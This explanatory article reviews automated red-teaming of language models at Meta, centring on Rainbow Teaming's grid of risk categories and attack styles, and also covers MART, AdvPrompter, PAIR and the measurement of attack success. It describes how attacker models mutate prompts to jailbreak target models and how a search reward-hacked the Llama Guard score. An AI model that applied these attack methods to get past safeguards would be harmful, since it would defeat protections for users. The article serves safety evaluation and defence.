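# Automated red-teaming research at Meta, including Rainbow Teaming

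## What is automated red-teaming, and how does Rainbow Teaming do it?

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave in order to find and fix its weaknesses. People red-team large language models, the systems behind chatbots, with adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to make the model give an unsafe, biased or wrong response. The model under test is called the target. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the AI company Anthropic's early attempts to discover, measure and reduce harmful outputs all at once.

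Automated red-teaming uses a second language model to attack the model being tested. Meta and two British universities introduced Rainbow Teaming, one such method, in February 2024. It fills a grid with prompts that each work against the target and differ from one another in subject and style, whereas most attack methods look for the prompt that works best.

### From human testers to language models

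Developers first relied on people to write test prompts by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind and New York University, argued that the expense of human annotation limits the number and variety of failures it finds. The paper gave the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after hostile users got it to send racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this attack.

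In their alternative, one language model writes test questions, the target answers them, and a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) picks out the harmful answers. They tried it on a chatbot built from Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The question-writing model started with only a one-line instruction to list questions to ask someone. It wrote half a million questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew offensive replies.

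The team then tried to raise that rate. The most effective technique was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the attacker for questions that drew offensive replies. It raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible". Perez and colleagues had expected this kind of repetition and included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A stronger penalty restored some variety but lowered the success rate, and at one setting the questions were about as varied and difficult as those written by paid human adversaries. No technique beat all the others on both variety and difficulty.

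Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), a later paper on automated red-teaming, describes it as a challenge in earlier work and adds a countermeasure to its own method for that reason, so the problem was not limited to Gopher. It matters because ten thousand examples of the same trick show a developer only one weakness.

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) set out to avoid this trade of variety for success. Their preprint also called the approach of Perez and colleagues a costly form of rejection sampling, which means writing prompts in bulk and discarding the failures. That description fits the first experiment, which used about 27 questions for each offensive reply, much better than the reinforcement-learning one, and it does not appear in the later conference version. Other automated attackers had a different limit.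 In PAIR, a 2023 method from outside Meta, one model repeatedly revises a prompt aimed at a single harmful behaviour. A person has to specify each behaviour, so the human work grows in proportion to the number of prompts.

Rainbow Teaming has twelve authors. Mikayel Samvelyan, Sharath Chandra Raparthy and Andrei Lupu contributed equally. In the version presented at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, these three and seven others list Meta as an affiliation: Manish Bhatt, Jakob Foerster, Eric Hambro, Minqi Jiang, Yuning Mao, Aram Markosyan and Roberta Raileanu. Five of those ten also list either University College London (UCL) or Oxford. The remaining two, Jack Parker-Holder and Tim Rocktäschel, list only UCL. The affiliations don't distinguish between Meta's labs, so they don't show who belonged to FAIR, the company's AI research lab. However, Samvelyan describes a PhD "at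 FAIR and UCL" in a 2024 doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*.

### Quality-diversity search

The method treats red-teaming as a quality-diversity search, a search for many solutions that are each good and that differ from one another. The formal version needs two functions. A fitness function *f* gives each solution *x* a number for how good it is. A descriptor function *d* maps each solution to a point *z* that records what kind of solution it is. For every *z*, the search looks for

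x\*(z) = the x that maximises f(x), subject to d(x) = z.

Ordinary optimisation has no condition on *d(x)* and returns the one solution with the highest *f(x)*. With the condition, each solution is compared only with others that have the same *d(x)*. In red-teaming, *x* is a prompt, *f(x)* is how unsafe a response it draws, and *d(x)* might be its subject and style. A highly effective prompt about fraud therefore cannot replace a moderately effective one about self-harm.

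The algorithm, MAP-Elites, comes from *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015). In one of the paper's examples, a user wants the fastest robot for each combination of height and weight, and divides both into intervals to form a grid. The algorithm generates some random designs and puts each in the cell for its height and weight. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, copies its design with a random change, measures the new robot's height, weight and speed, and places it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. The best design so far in each cell is called its elite, and the whole grid is called the archive.

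Searching all the cells together helps the search in each one. The best starting point for a tall, light robot may turn out to be an altered short one, which Mouret and Clune call goal switching. They cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions in each cell than separate searches did. They also warn that some cells may stay empty, either because no such robot can exist or because the search never reaches it. MAP-Elites also takes a lot of computation because it needs many fitness evaluations, as Mouret noted in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018).

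Shortly before Rainbow Teaming, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) used this algorithm in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* to find football situations in which a trained team of software agents makes mistakes. Four of the paper's five authors also wrote Rainbow Teaming. Their system, MADRID, tested TiZero, which had learned simulated eleven-a-side football over 45 days on a large computing cluster. MADRID divided the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball. In each cell it looked for the arrangement of players with the highest regret, which is the gap between what some other policy achieved from that position and what TiZero achieved. It found TiZero passing to teammates who were plainly offside and shooting into its own goal. Samvelyan's thesis presents Rainbow Teaming as the same methodology applied to language models, though several parts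 had to change.

| | Robot example | MADRID | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | A robot design | Starting positions of 20 players and the ball | A prompt |
| One cell | A height and a weight | A ball position and a rival policy | A risk category and an attack style |
| Source of new solutions | Random change | Random noise in the positions | A language model rewrites a stored prompt |
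| Choice of cell | By measurement, afterwards | By measurement, afterwards | In advance |
| Test for replacement | Higher speed | Higher regret | A second language model prefers the new result |

### One iteration

The safety archive is a grid of ten by ten. One side lists risk categories, among them violence and hate, criminal planning, self-harm, fraud and scams, and terrorism. They extend the list behind Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe prompts and responses. The other side lists attack styles, which concern the manner of the request: role play, slang, misspellings, emotional manipulation, historical scenarios and five more. A descriptor is one pair of categories, and each of the 100 cells holds at most one prompt. To get started, a language model writes a first set of prompts from the risk categories and then restyles them. (The first preprint drew its starting prompts from Anthropic's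 red-teaming data instead.)

Suppose the archive holds a prompt about criminal planning that uses role play. The algorithm picks it as the parent at random, with every stored prompt equally likely to be chosen. It separately picks a different descriptor for the new prompt, such as fraud and scams with misspellings. The mutator, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, then rewrites the prompt in two steps, one for each feature. The first step changes the request to fraud and can keep the role play. The second rewrites the result with misspellings.

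Rainbow Teaming then filters out candidates that are too similar to their parent. It compares the two using BLEU, a score from machine-translation research that measures how much two texts share the same sequences of words, and keeps only candidates that score below 0.6. About 24% of candidates fail.

A candidate that passes goes to the target. A judge, also a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, compares the target's response with the stored response to the prompt already in the cell for fraud and misspellings. If the judge picks the new response as more harmful, the candidate replaces the old prompt. If the cell is empty, the candidate fills it without a comparison, so a full archive may contain fewer than 100 working prompts. The parent stays in its own cell. The new prompt may become a parent in a later iteration and produce a prompt for cybercrime and slang, so a much altered version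 of its phrasing can end up in other cells.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested whether moving prompts between cells matters. They ran one version that wrote every candidate prompt from scratch and another that mutated prompts only within their own cell. Both did worse than the full method against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-chat.

Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell in advance, unlike MAP-Elites. The paper gives good reasons for this: a classifier might sort new prompts wrongly, and an undirected mutator might produce few or no prompts in some categories. The formal definition requires every solution to satisfy *d(x) = z*, but in practice the mutator is only instructed to meet this condition, and no later step of the search checks whether it did. The judge does not see the prompts. It is told only to pick the more unethical, illegal or dangerous response, and its instructions don't mention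 the cell's category, so a response can win even if its harm belongs to a different category.

The categories also overlap, so without the filter the search tends to copy one strong prompt across many cells and change little but the subject. In a test, switching the filter off raised the similarity of the archive's prompts to one another (self-BLEU, where lower means more varied) from 0.42 to 0.79, and the success rate from 92% to 99%. Perez and colleagues ran into the same trade-off between success and variety. Rainbow Teaming limits it partly through the grid and partly through a threshold that its designers chose by hand.

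Samvelyan and colleagues also chose the grid by hand, including its fixed list of ten risks. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* compares real red-teaming to looking for a vaguely described needle in a haystack full of different needles, but a fixed list assumes that someone has already described the risks to look for. The Rainbow Teaming paper lists the fixed categories as a limitation and suggests that future versions might discover their own.

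### Which cell comes next

The algorithm does not pick the new descriptor evenly. It favours cells whose current prompts are weak, and for this purpose alone it computes a fitness *F(z)*, the probability Llama Guard assigns to the stored response in cell *z* being unsafe. A preference for low fitness requires a rule of the form

p(z) ∝ exp(−F(z) / t),

where *t*, the temperature, sets how strong the preference is. The safety experiments used *t* = 0.1. Compare a cell with fitness 0.2 to one with fitness 0.9. The exponents are −2 and −9, so the weaker cell is exp(7), or about 1,100, times as likely to come up. With *t* = 1 it would be only twice as likely. In an archive with one cell at 0.2 and the other 99 at 0.9, the weak cell would receive about 92% of the attempts.

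The published pseudocode gives exp(F[z]/t), without a minus sign, in the preprint, the NeurIPS version and Samvelyan's thesis. The comment next to it says "Bias towards low fitness archive cells", but the formula as written favors high-fitness cells. At a temperature of 0.1, it makes the cell at 0.9 about 1,100 times as likely to be chosen as the cell at 0.2, so the search would concentrate on cells where it has already succeeded. The paper's main text agrees with the comment, so the missing sign is probably a notation error, but anyone who rebuilds the method from the pseudocode has to correct it. Perez and colleagues had used an expression of the same form with the same temperature, but the positive sign was right there because they were picking successful questions for the attacker to imitate.

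### Why the judge compares pairs

Samvelyan and colleagues used a judge rather than Llama Guard's score to decide which prompt stays in the archive, for two reasons. Zheng and colleagues (2023) had found that language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one. A score also has a maximum, and once a stored prompt reaches it, no later prompt can beat it, even if the later prompt draws a much worse response.

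A language model comparing two answers may favour whichever comes first. Rainbow Teaming therefore has the judge compare each pair four times, twice in each order, and takes the majority verdict.

The team tested the choice with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see its effect. Without the judge, a candidate replaced the stored prompt whenever Llama Guard gave its response a higher probability of being unsafe. This version scored better than the original according to Llama Guard but worse according to OpenAI's GPT-4, which was not used in the search. It also soon stopped improving, because scores reached the cap of 1.0 and few candidates could replace stored prompts. The version with the judge kept updating its archive even after successful prompts had filled it.

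The researchers read this as reward hacking, in which a search exploits flaws in its measure of success without getting better at the task. The set-up supports this reading, because the GPT-4 test counted responses that were unsafe in any way, while Llama Guard counted only violations of the cell's own category. Responses that truly violated their category should therefore have passed both tests. The ablation cannot show that the judge has no flaws of its own, because GPT-4 is also a language model and may share some of them. The ablation also used different starting prompts and slightly different mutation instructions from the main experiments, so the success rates are not comparable.

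### What a run costs

Each iteration takes seven model calls: two for the mutator, one for the target and four for the judge. A run of 2,000 iterations takes 14,000 calls, each handling a batch of prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues give the batch size as 16 in their discussion of compute and as 32 in their table of settings for the safety experiments, so a run produces between 32,000 and 64,000 candidates to fill 100 cells, or 320 to 640 per cell. The researchers expect stronger models to help here. If the judge were reliable in a single call, each iteration would take four calls.

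A run took about two days. Over the course of the project, the team had between 128 and 256 A100s, which are Nvidia data-centre processors, but it spread its runs across many machines at once, so we can't tell from these numbers how much computing a single run used. Samvelyan and colleagues consider the method's cost competitive with that of paying people to write prompts, and note that snapshots from earlier in a run can supply more prompts at no extra cost. Outside groups can't simply repeat the experiment, because the team withheld the mutator's instructions to prevent misuse.

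The Rainbow Teaming paper also argues that the method is safer to publish because it needs so much computing. Someone who wants one particular piece of harmful text would do better with a tool that needs less, such as PAIR, because an undirected search is unlikely to produce that text. This argument holds for the ten-by-ten archive but is weaker for the method in general, since the NeurIPS version of the paper also aims Rainbow Teaming at the 100 specified behaviours of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark.

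## How often did the prompts succeed, and what do the numbers measure?

In its main experiments, Rainbow Teaming ran for 2,000 iterations against small chat models released in 2023 and 2024, and GPT-4 then classified the responses to the prompts in each final archive. About 92% of the prompts drew an unsafe response from Llama 2-chat 7B, and the rate for Llama 3-Instruct 8B was about the same. It was 98% for Mistral 7B and for Vicuna 7B, a chatbot that outside researchers built from Llama 2. These rates are averages of three runs. Larger models did little better, with rates of 90% or more for the Llama 2-chat models with 13 and 70 billion parameters.

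These percentages describe the final archive, not the attempts. A run produces at least 32,000 candidates for 100 cells, and a rate of 92% means that about 92 of those cells ended with a working prompt. Perez and colleagues reported 3.7% for their first experiment, but that was a share of every question their model wrote, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that "attack success rate" sounds like the fraction of attacks that succeed, but studies usually report the fraction of goals that the attacker reached by some means. Researchers can raise that fraction by allowing more attempts per goal.

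### Reuse, repetition and system prompts

Two reduced versions of Rainbow Teaming did worse than the full method. One wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other never moved prompts between cells. Samvelyan describes both as otherwise identical to the full method, so each drop comes from the missing part. The paper plots these results without printing the numbers. It calls the two versions baselines, but comparing Rainbow Teaming with reduced forms of itself doesn't test whether it beats anyone else's method.

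A trivia experiment measured how much it helps to build on existing questions. The method searched for factual questions that Llama 2-chat 7B gets wrong, sorted by topic, question word and length. A question succeeded if the judge considered it factual and preferred the answer of the larger Llama 2-chat 70B. One successful question asked for the name of the ship in *Moby-Dick*, and the small model answered "USS Enterprise". A successful question had a fitness of 1, and a failed question that filled an otherwise empty cell had 0.1. Average fitness was 0.91 for the full method and 0.79 for a version that wrote each question from scratch, which implies successes in roughly 90% and 77% of cells. However, the judge both selected the questions and supplied the final score, and the paper reports no human check on the larger model's answers.

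A worse archive can also have a higher success rate. Removing the similarity filter raised the success rate by seven points, to 99%, but made the prompts much more repetitive by self-BLEU and three other measures. One of these was file compression, which shortens repeated text. It shrank the filtered archive to about a third of its size and the unfiltered one to less than a sixth.

The target model's system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation, made a much larger difference. The main experiments used none, and attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B succeeded 92% of the time according to GPT-4 and 95% according to Llama Guard. A system prompt that asked only for helpfulness lowered these rates to 82% and 93%. Llama 2's original system prompt, which asked the model to be safe as well as helpful, lowered them to 51% and 74%, but Meta had already withdrawn it because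 it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

### Transfer between models

Samvelyan and colleagues also tried each model's archives on the other models and on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In these tests, the target model answered each prompt four times, and the prompt counted as successful if Llama Guard classified any of the responses as unsafe.

| Search aimed at | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
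|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, an archive's success rate fell by about half when its prompts were tried on a new model, but the drop varied greatly with the direction of transfer. Prompts found against Llama 2 worked on Mistral 64% of the time, while prompts found against Mistral worked on Llama 2 only 1% of the time. This is probably because prompts can succeed against a weakly defended model without getting around firm refusals. Shared ancestry mattered less. Prompts found against Vicuna, which derives from Llama 2, worked on Mistral 93% of the time but on Llama 2-chat only 3% of the time.

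Testing a model with a ready-made list of prompts can understate how often attacks can succeed against it. Prompts from Mistral's archive had a 1% success rate on Llama 2-chat, although a search aimed at that model reached 95%.

Prompts found against Llama 3 had the highest success rate on GPT-4o, at 66%. The paper takes this as a sign that open and closed models do not differ significantly. A single closed model is weak evidence for that, especially as its rate varied from 12% to 66% depending on the archive. The paper reports no search for prompts against GPT-4o itself.

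### When someone else chooses the request

In all of these experiments, the search could use any request within a broad category. Any prompt about fraud can fill a fraud cell, for example, so the search can settle on the request the model is least likely to refuse. A person who wants one particular thing can't switch to an easier request, and neither could Rainbow Teaming in the JailbreakBench experiment.

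*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) lists 100 specific harmful behaviours in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Just over half are original, and the rest come from earlier datasets. Samvelyan and colleagues kept their ten attack styles and produced 1,000 prompts, ten for each behaviour, apparently against Llama 2-chat 7B. Each prompt again had four chances to succeed. The benchmark's own classifier classified 8 prompts as successful, covering 7 behaviours, while Llama Guard classified 66 as successful, covering 41.

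PAIR, which works on one specified behaviour at a time, did worse than Rainbow Teaming. When PAIR used the same Llama 2 model as its attacker, the benchmark's classifier counted one success among its 2,000 prompts, and Llama Guard counted 14 across 11 behaviours. PAIR's prompts also repeated one another more, with a self-BLEU of 0.74, against 0.51 for Rainbow Teaming. The paper lists another PAIR result, from Chao and colleagues, in which a different attacker model succeeded on 4 behaviours. Rainbow Teaming did better in both comparisons, but its lead in the second, 7 behaviours to 4 out of 100, is too small to support a firm conclusion. The paper also doesn't report how many candidates Rainbow Teaming generated to get its 1,000 prompts, so the comparisons don't show which method needs less effort.

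The success rate fell from over 90% to 0.8% of prompts partly because the search had ten times as many cells to fill and the benchmark's classifier applies a different test from GPT-4's. But Llama Guard's figure also fell, from 95% to 6.6%, even with four chances per prompt. Much of the headline rate therefore seems to depend on letting the search select the requests.

Counting the best of four responses raises all of these numbers. If a prompt has probability *p* of drawing a harmful response each time, the probability of at least one success in *k* tries is

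1 − (1 − p)^k.

With *p* = 10%, the chance that at least one of four tries succeeds is 34%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests, with no attack added, to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, using a setting that made its responses very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. In an earlier study that also allowed about 50 tries, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% on the same requests, though with a slightly different classifier.

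Samvelyan and colleagues defend their scoring by arguing that real users retry too. That is reasonable, and they gave PAIR the same four attempts when they ran it. However, the paper doesn't include the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, which is to repeat the plain request just as many times and count how many behaviours that alone elicits.

### Do the classifiers agree with people?

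GPT-4 and Llama Guard disagreed most when Llama 2 had its safety system prompt. GPT-4 marked 51% of responses as unsafe, and Llama Guard marked 74%. Llama Guard's figure should be lower, because it counts only responses that are unsafe in the cell's own category. Yet at least 23% of all responses were unsafe according to Llama Guard but not GPT-4. Errors by Llama Guard would also affect the search, because its scores steer the choice of cells. If it wrongly marks a response as unsafe, the search will seldom try to improve on that prompt.

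Samvelyan and colleagues compared the labels from both classifiers, GPT-4 and Llama Guard, with human labels. They drew 100 prompts and responses at random from archives for the 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-chat models, some with the safety system prompt and some without. Four of the paper's authors labelled them in a single session, using Llama Guard's list of harms, without knowing the mix of archives or what success rate to expect. On average, they labelled 70% of the responses unsafe, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard. Two people's labels matched 83% of the time. GPT-4's labels matched people's 81% of the time and Llama Guard's did 78% of the time, and the researchers concluded that both classifiers are good stand-ins for human judgement.

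For the overall rate that seems fair, but raw agreement makes the individual verdicts look better than they are. If two raters each labelled 70% of responses unsafe at random, they would still agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The paper's figures imply a kappa of roughly 0.60 between two people, 0.56 between GPT-4 and people, and 0.44 between Llama Guard and people. GPT-4 agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with one another, and Llama Guard did clearly worse. The four annotators had helped invent the method, and they labelled no responses from Llama 3, Mistral or Vicuna.

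Without labels for those models, small differences between them are hard to interpret. Suppose that the true success rate is α. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a classifier will on average report

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes it catches and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. In one of their examples, attacks succeed half the time on each of two models and the classifier is 80% accurate on both. It still reports 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. The gap between 92% for the Llama models and 98% for Mistral could come about in this way. The transfer results are better evidence that Llama 2 was harder to attack, since classifier error is unlikely to explain a difference between 64% and 1%.

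In the cybersecurity experiment, human experts found fewer successes than the classifier did. The search looked for prompts that would get a model to help with cyberattacks, and sorted them by length and by attack tactic, such as stealing data or avoiding detection. A classifier made of two models, Llama 2-chat 70B and CodeLlama 34B, judged prompts during the search and also scored the result. Its scores gave a 100% success rate against all four targets. The experts, who examined one run, put the rate at 94% for Llama 2-chat 7B, 92% for CodeLlama 7B, and 80% for both Llama 2-chat 70B and CodeLlama 34B.

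A perfect score is weak evidence of success when the search has optimised for the same test. The two targets with the widest gaps were also the two models that made up the classifier, so either the models' size or their use in the classifier could explain the gaps. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy and call for a better way to evaluate cybersecurity prompts.

Later work found overcounting with other attacks. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers in Munich and Montreal collected 6,642 human labels for responses to five kinds of attack, including PAIR. On a balanced subset, four safety classifiers, one of them a later version of Llama Guard, did little better than chance. This result understates how well the classifiers do in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that a separate classifier had already flagged as harmful. That excluded most of the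 plain refusals, which are easy to classify.

Two of the findings still apply to Rainbow Teaming. First, an attack that samples many candidates produces false alarms along with real successes, and in one comparison the attack that looked strongest came last after the researchers corrected for this. Second, the classifiers tended to make the same mistakes. When three of them were wrong about a response, the fourth was much less accurate than usual, with an accuracy of 17% in one case. Rainbow Teaming tries hundreds of candidates per cell, so it was sensible to score the archive with GPT-4, which took no part in the search. But a second classifier will miss some of the first one's errors if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

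### What counts as success

Even with a perfect classifier, the success rate would depend on the definition of harm it applied. In the Rainbow Teaming experiments, GPT-4 had to judge whether a text contained language that "could be considered offensive, harmful, illegal, or inappropriate" on any of ten topics. By that standard, an insult counts as much as working instructions for a crime. The JailbreakBench classifier tests more narrowly whether the response carries out a particular harmful request.

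In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a model doing what a request asks and producing something that could cause harm. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, 23 did not define harm and only five developed their own definition. Most of the others took one from an earlier dataset, classifier or set of instructions.

They then applied eight evaluators to the same responses from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, both of which Rainbow Teaming had also attacked. For an attack that adds a computed string of characters to each request, the success rate on Llama 3 ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator. The evaluator that reported 1.9% for Llama 3 reported 4.4% for Llama 2, while the one that reported 7.7% for Llama 3 reported 3.5% for Llama 2, so the two disagreed about which model was weaker. The human labels,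 all by one person, gave nearly equal rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. Still, all eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, and all eight ranked a second, much stronger attack far above this one. This suggests that the choice of evaluator can change the result when success rates are close, but is unlikely to reverse a large difference.

On JailbreakBench, the choice of classifier greatly changed the number of successes. At least 58 of the 66 responses that Llama Guard counted as successes failed the benchmark's own test. The evidence favours the lower count. Chao and colleagues compared six classifiers with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 examples. The classifier they recommend, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with special instructions, agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time, while the original Llama Guard agreed 72.0% of the time. Llama Guard's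 main fault in that test was missing 60.9% of the successful attacks. On Rainbow Teaming's prompts it seems to have made the opposite error, counting failed attacks as successes, so its accuracy on one set of responses doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another.

The benchmark's method may also count too many responses as successes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators on two sets of human-labelled responses. On one set, about a third of the successes that the JailbreakBench method reported were failures according to the human labels. On the other, its F1 score, which combines missed successes and false alarms, was the lowest of the six. Two methods that break the verdict into smaller questions did better on both sets. Mu ran the JailbreakBench instructions on a different underlying model, so the error rates don't carry over directly.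 But if the classifier in the Rainbow Teaming experiment also overcounted successes, the true number was below 8.

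## Does training on generated prompts make models safer?

Researchers usually fix the weaknesses found in red-teaming with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on adversarial prompts paired with better responses. Meta's researchers tried this with several automated attackers between 2023 and 2025, and the models became much harder to attack with the kinds of prompts they had trained on. The protection was weaker when the researchers ran the attacker again on the trained model. In the earlier experiments, they also did little to check whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

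### MART

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), from Meta's GenAI group, came out three months before Rainbow Teaming and shares an author with it, Yuning Mao. The team trained an attacker model and a target model in alternating rounds. Both began as LLaMA 65B, from Meta's first Llama generation, which the team had fine-tuned to follow instructions but not to be safe. The team also wrote about 2,400 seed prompts, sorted them by topic and attack style, the same two dimensions Rainbow Teaming's grid later used, and kept about 700 for testing.

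In each round, the attacker writes prompts similar to those that worked in the previous round, and the target answers them. Two reward models, which stand in for human raters, then score each answer for safety and helpfulness. If the safety score is low, the prompt worked, and the attacker trains on it. If both scores are high, the target trains on its own answer.

The helpfulness score keeps blunt refusals out of the training data. In one of the paper's examples, the team excluded a refusal that scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness. They included an answer to a question about dodging taxes that scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness. It warned that dodging taxes was illegal and suggested legal ways to save money.

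Under these rules, the target trains mostly on prompts it already handled well. A prompt that gets an unsafe answer is used to train the attacker, and is added to the target's training data only if another answer to the same prompt passes. There were few good answers in the first round, so the team generated more by putting a safety instruction in front of the prompts. In the last round, the team sampled several answers per prompt.

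According to the safety reward model, the share of unsafe answers to the test prompts fell from 31.4% to 15.4% after one round and to 4.8% after four, a total reduction of 84.7%. Human annotators found a reduction of 53.7%.

| Unsafe answers to the test prompts | Reward model | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Before MART | 31.4% | 17.2% |
| After four rounds | 4.8% | 8.0% |
| ChatGPT | 2.9% | 5.7% |
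| GPT-4 | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| Llama 2-chat 70B | 2.1% | 4.2% |

Ge and colleagues added the human check because the reward model used to score the results had also selected the training answers, so the target might have learned to score well without becoming safer. The first two rows are consistent with this, since the reward model flagged many more answers than people did before training and fewer afterwards. However, it also flagged only about half as many as people did for ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had not trained against it. A more likely explanation is that it flagged too many of the untrained model's answers and too few from all the safer models. In any case, its error rates must have changed between the first two rows, because a classifier with fixed error rates cannot show a fall of 26.6 points when the true rate falls by 9.2.

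The human figures are therefore more reliable, and by that measure violations fell by about half. On a separate set of adversarial prompts from Anthropic, the drop was larger, from 12.1% to 4.9%. MART still did worse than Llama 2-chat 70B, but Meta had used more than 350 people to red-team the Llama 2 models.

The target improved faster than the attacker, whose success rate fell from about 30% in the first two rounds to 20% and then 10%. The team stopped there because so few attacks worked that it was hard to collect enough data for another round. They suggested that further progress would need other attack methods or human testers. Helpfulness on one test set fell by 3 to 4% between the first round and the fourth.

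Still, an attacker that learned worked better than a fixed model that imitated example prompts, which found the fewest weaknesses and improved the target's safety least. GCG, an attack that adds a computed string of characters to a request, did best in the first round but stopped working once the target had trained against it.

### Training on Rainbow Teaming's archives

Samvelyan and colleagues ran a simpler experiment with a single round of training. They generated 1,500 prompts against Llama 2-chat 7B, in 15 archives, and used 12 archives for training and three for testing. Llama 2-chat 70B, given a special system prompt, wrote a safe refusal for each of the 1,200 training prompts, and they trained the 7B model on these prompts and refusals.

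Before training, 92% of the 300 test prompts succeeded according to GPT-4 and 95% according to Llama Guard. After training, the rates were 0.3% and 0.7%, or about one and two prompts. The test prompts were not in the training data, but they came from the same mutator and covered the same ten risks and ten attack styles. The model could have done well just by learning to recognise the mutator's style.

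The success rate of PAIR, a different kind of attack, fell from 14% to 0% on JailbreakBench, as judged by Llama Guard. This is weak evidence, because PAIR had barely worked on the model before. The 14% probably comes from dividing PAIR's 14 successful prompts by the benchmark's 100 behaviours, and the benchmark's own classifier had counted only one success.

The researchers then ran Rainbow Teaming again on the trained model. After 2,000 iterations, 39% of the prompts in the archive succeeded, down from 92%. This was a harder test than the 300 test prompts, which exploited the old model's weaknesses and which the new model had learned to refuse from similar prompts in its training data. The second run could adapt to the new model, making hundreds of attempts per cell and keeping whatever still worked, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do. The 39% figure may still slightly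 understate the model's vulnerability, since the attacker used the same grid and mutator as before.

The side effects the team measured were small. Scores fell from 0.224 to 0.219 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 0.412 to 0.405 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Scores given by a reward model fell from 0.518 to 0.513 for helpfulness and rose from 0.883 to 0.897 for safety.

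The paper reports no direct test of whether the model refuses harmless requests, including ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. A model trained only on refusals may well start refusing these too, and Meta had already withdrawn Llama 2's safety system prompt for causing that problem. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute the small loss of helpfulness to training only on adversarial prompts, and suggest mixing in ordinary ones.

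The researchers also didn't compare the archives with another training set, such as 1,200 human-written prompts. The experiment therefore can't show that the archives' variety, which was the reason for using quality-diversity search, caused the improvement. The researchers expected more rounds of attack and training to make the model more robust, but they ran only one.

### AdvPrompter

*AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, April 2024) presented a faster attacker from FAIR. The attacker is a language model trained to add a short, readable phrase to a given harmful request so that the target is more likely to comply. In each round of training, a search finds natural-sounding phrases that raise the probability of a compliant answer, and the attacker then trains on them. As the attacker improves, it supplies the search with better candidates.

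The search uses the probabilities that the target assigns to possible outputs. It doesn't need the target's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would alter the output and require full access to the model. Rainbow Teaming needs even less access because it uses only the text of the target's responses.

The trained attacker writes a prompt in one or two seconds, about 800 times faster than earlier methods, which solve a new optimisation problem for every prompt and can take 20 minutes or more. This comparison excludes the time to train the attacker, about 16 hours on two A100 processors for a target with 7 billion parameters. If the older methods ran on similar hardware, training the attacker saves time overall after about 50 prompts.

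Paulus and colleagues generated 2,000 prompts for each of two target models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, paired them with refusals and fine-tuned the models on them. They then gave the attacker six attempts at each request in a validation set. The share of requests on which it succeeded fell from 81.8% to 3.8% for Vicuna and from 93.3% to 1.9% for Mistral, while MMLU scores fell by 0.3 points or less.

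These figures warrant some caution because the paper's standard test counted an attack as failed if the response contained a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", and fine-tuning had taught the models to produce such phrases. The researchers give an example of a response that begins with an apology and then supplies the harmful material. They also report no test of whether the models refuse harmless requests.

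When the team trained the attacker further against the fine-tuned models, it was about a third as effective as against the original models. Rainbow Teaming's second run gave a similar result, with a success rate a little over two-fifths of the original. In both experiments, training stopped nearly all the old attacks from working but only partly protected the model from an attacker that could adapt.

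### Training the attacker and target together

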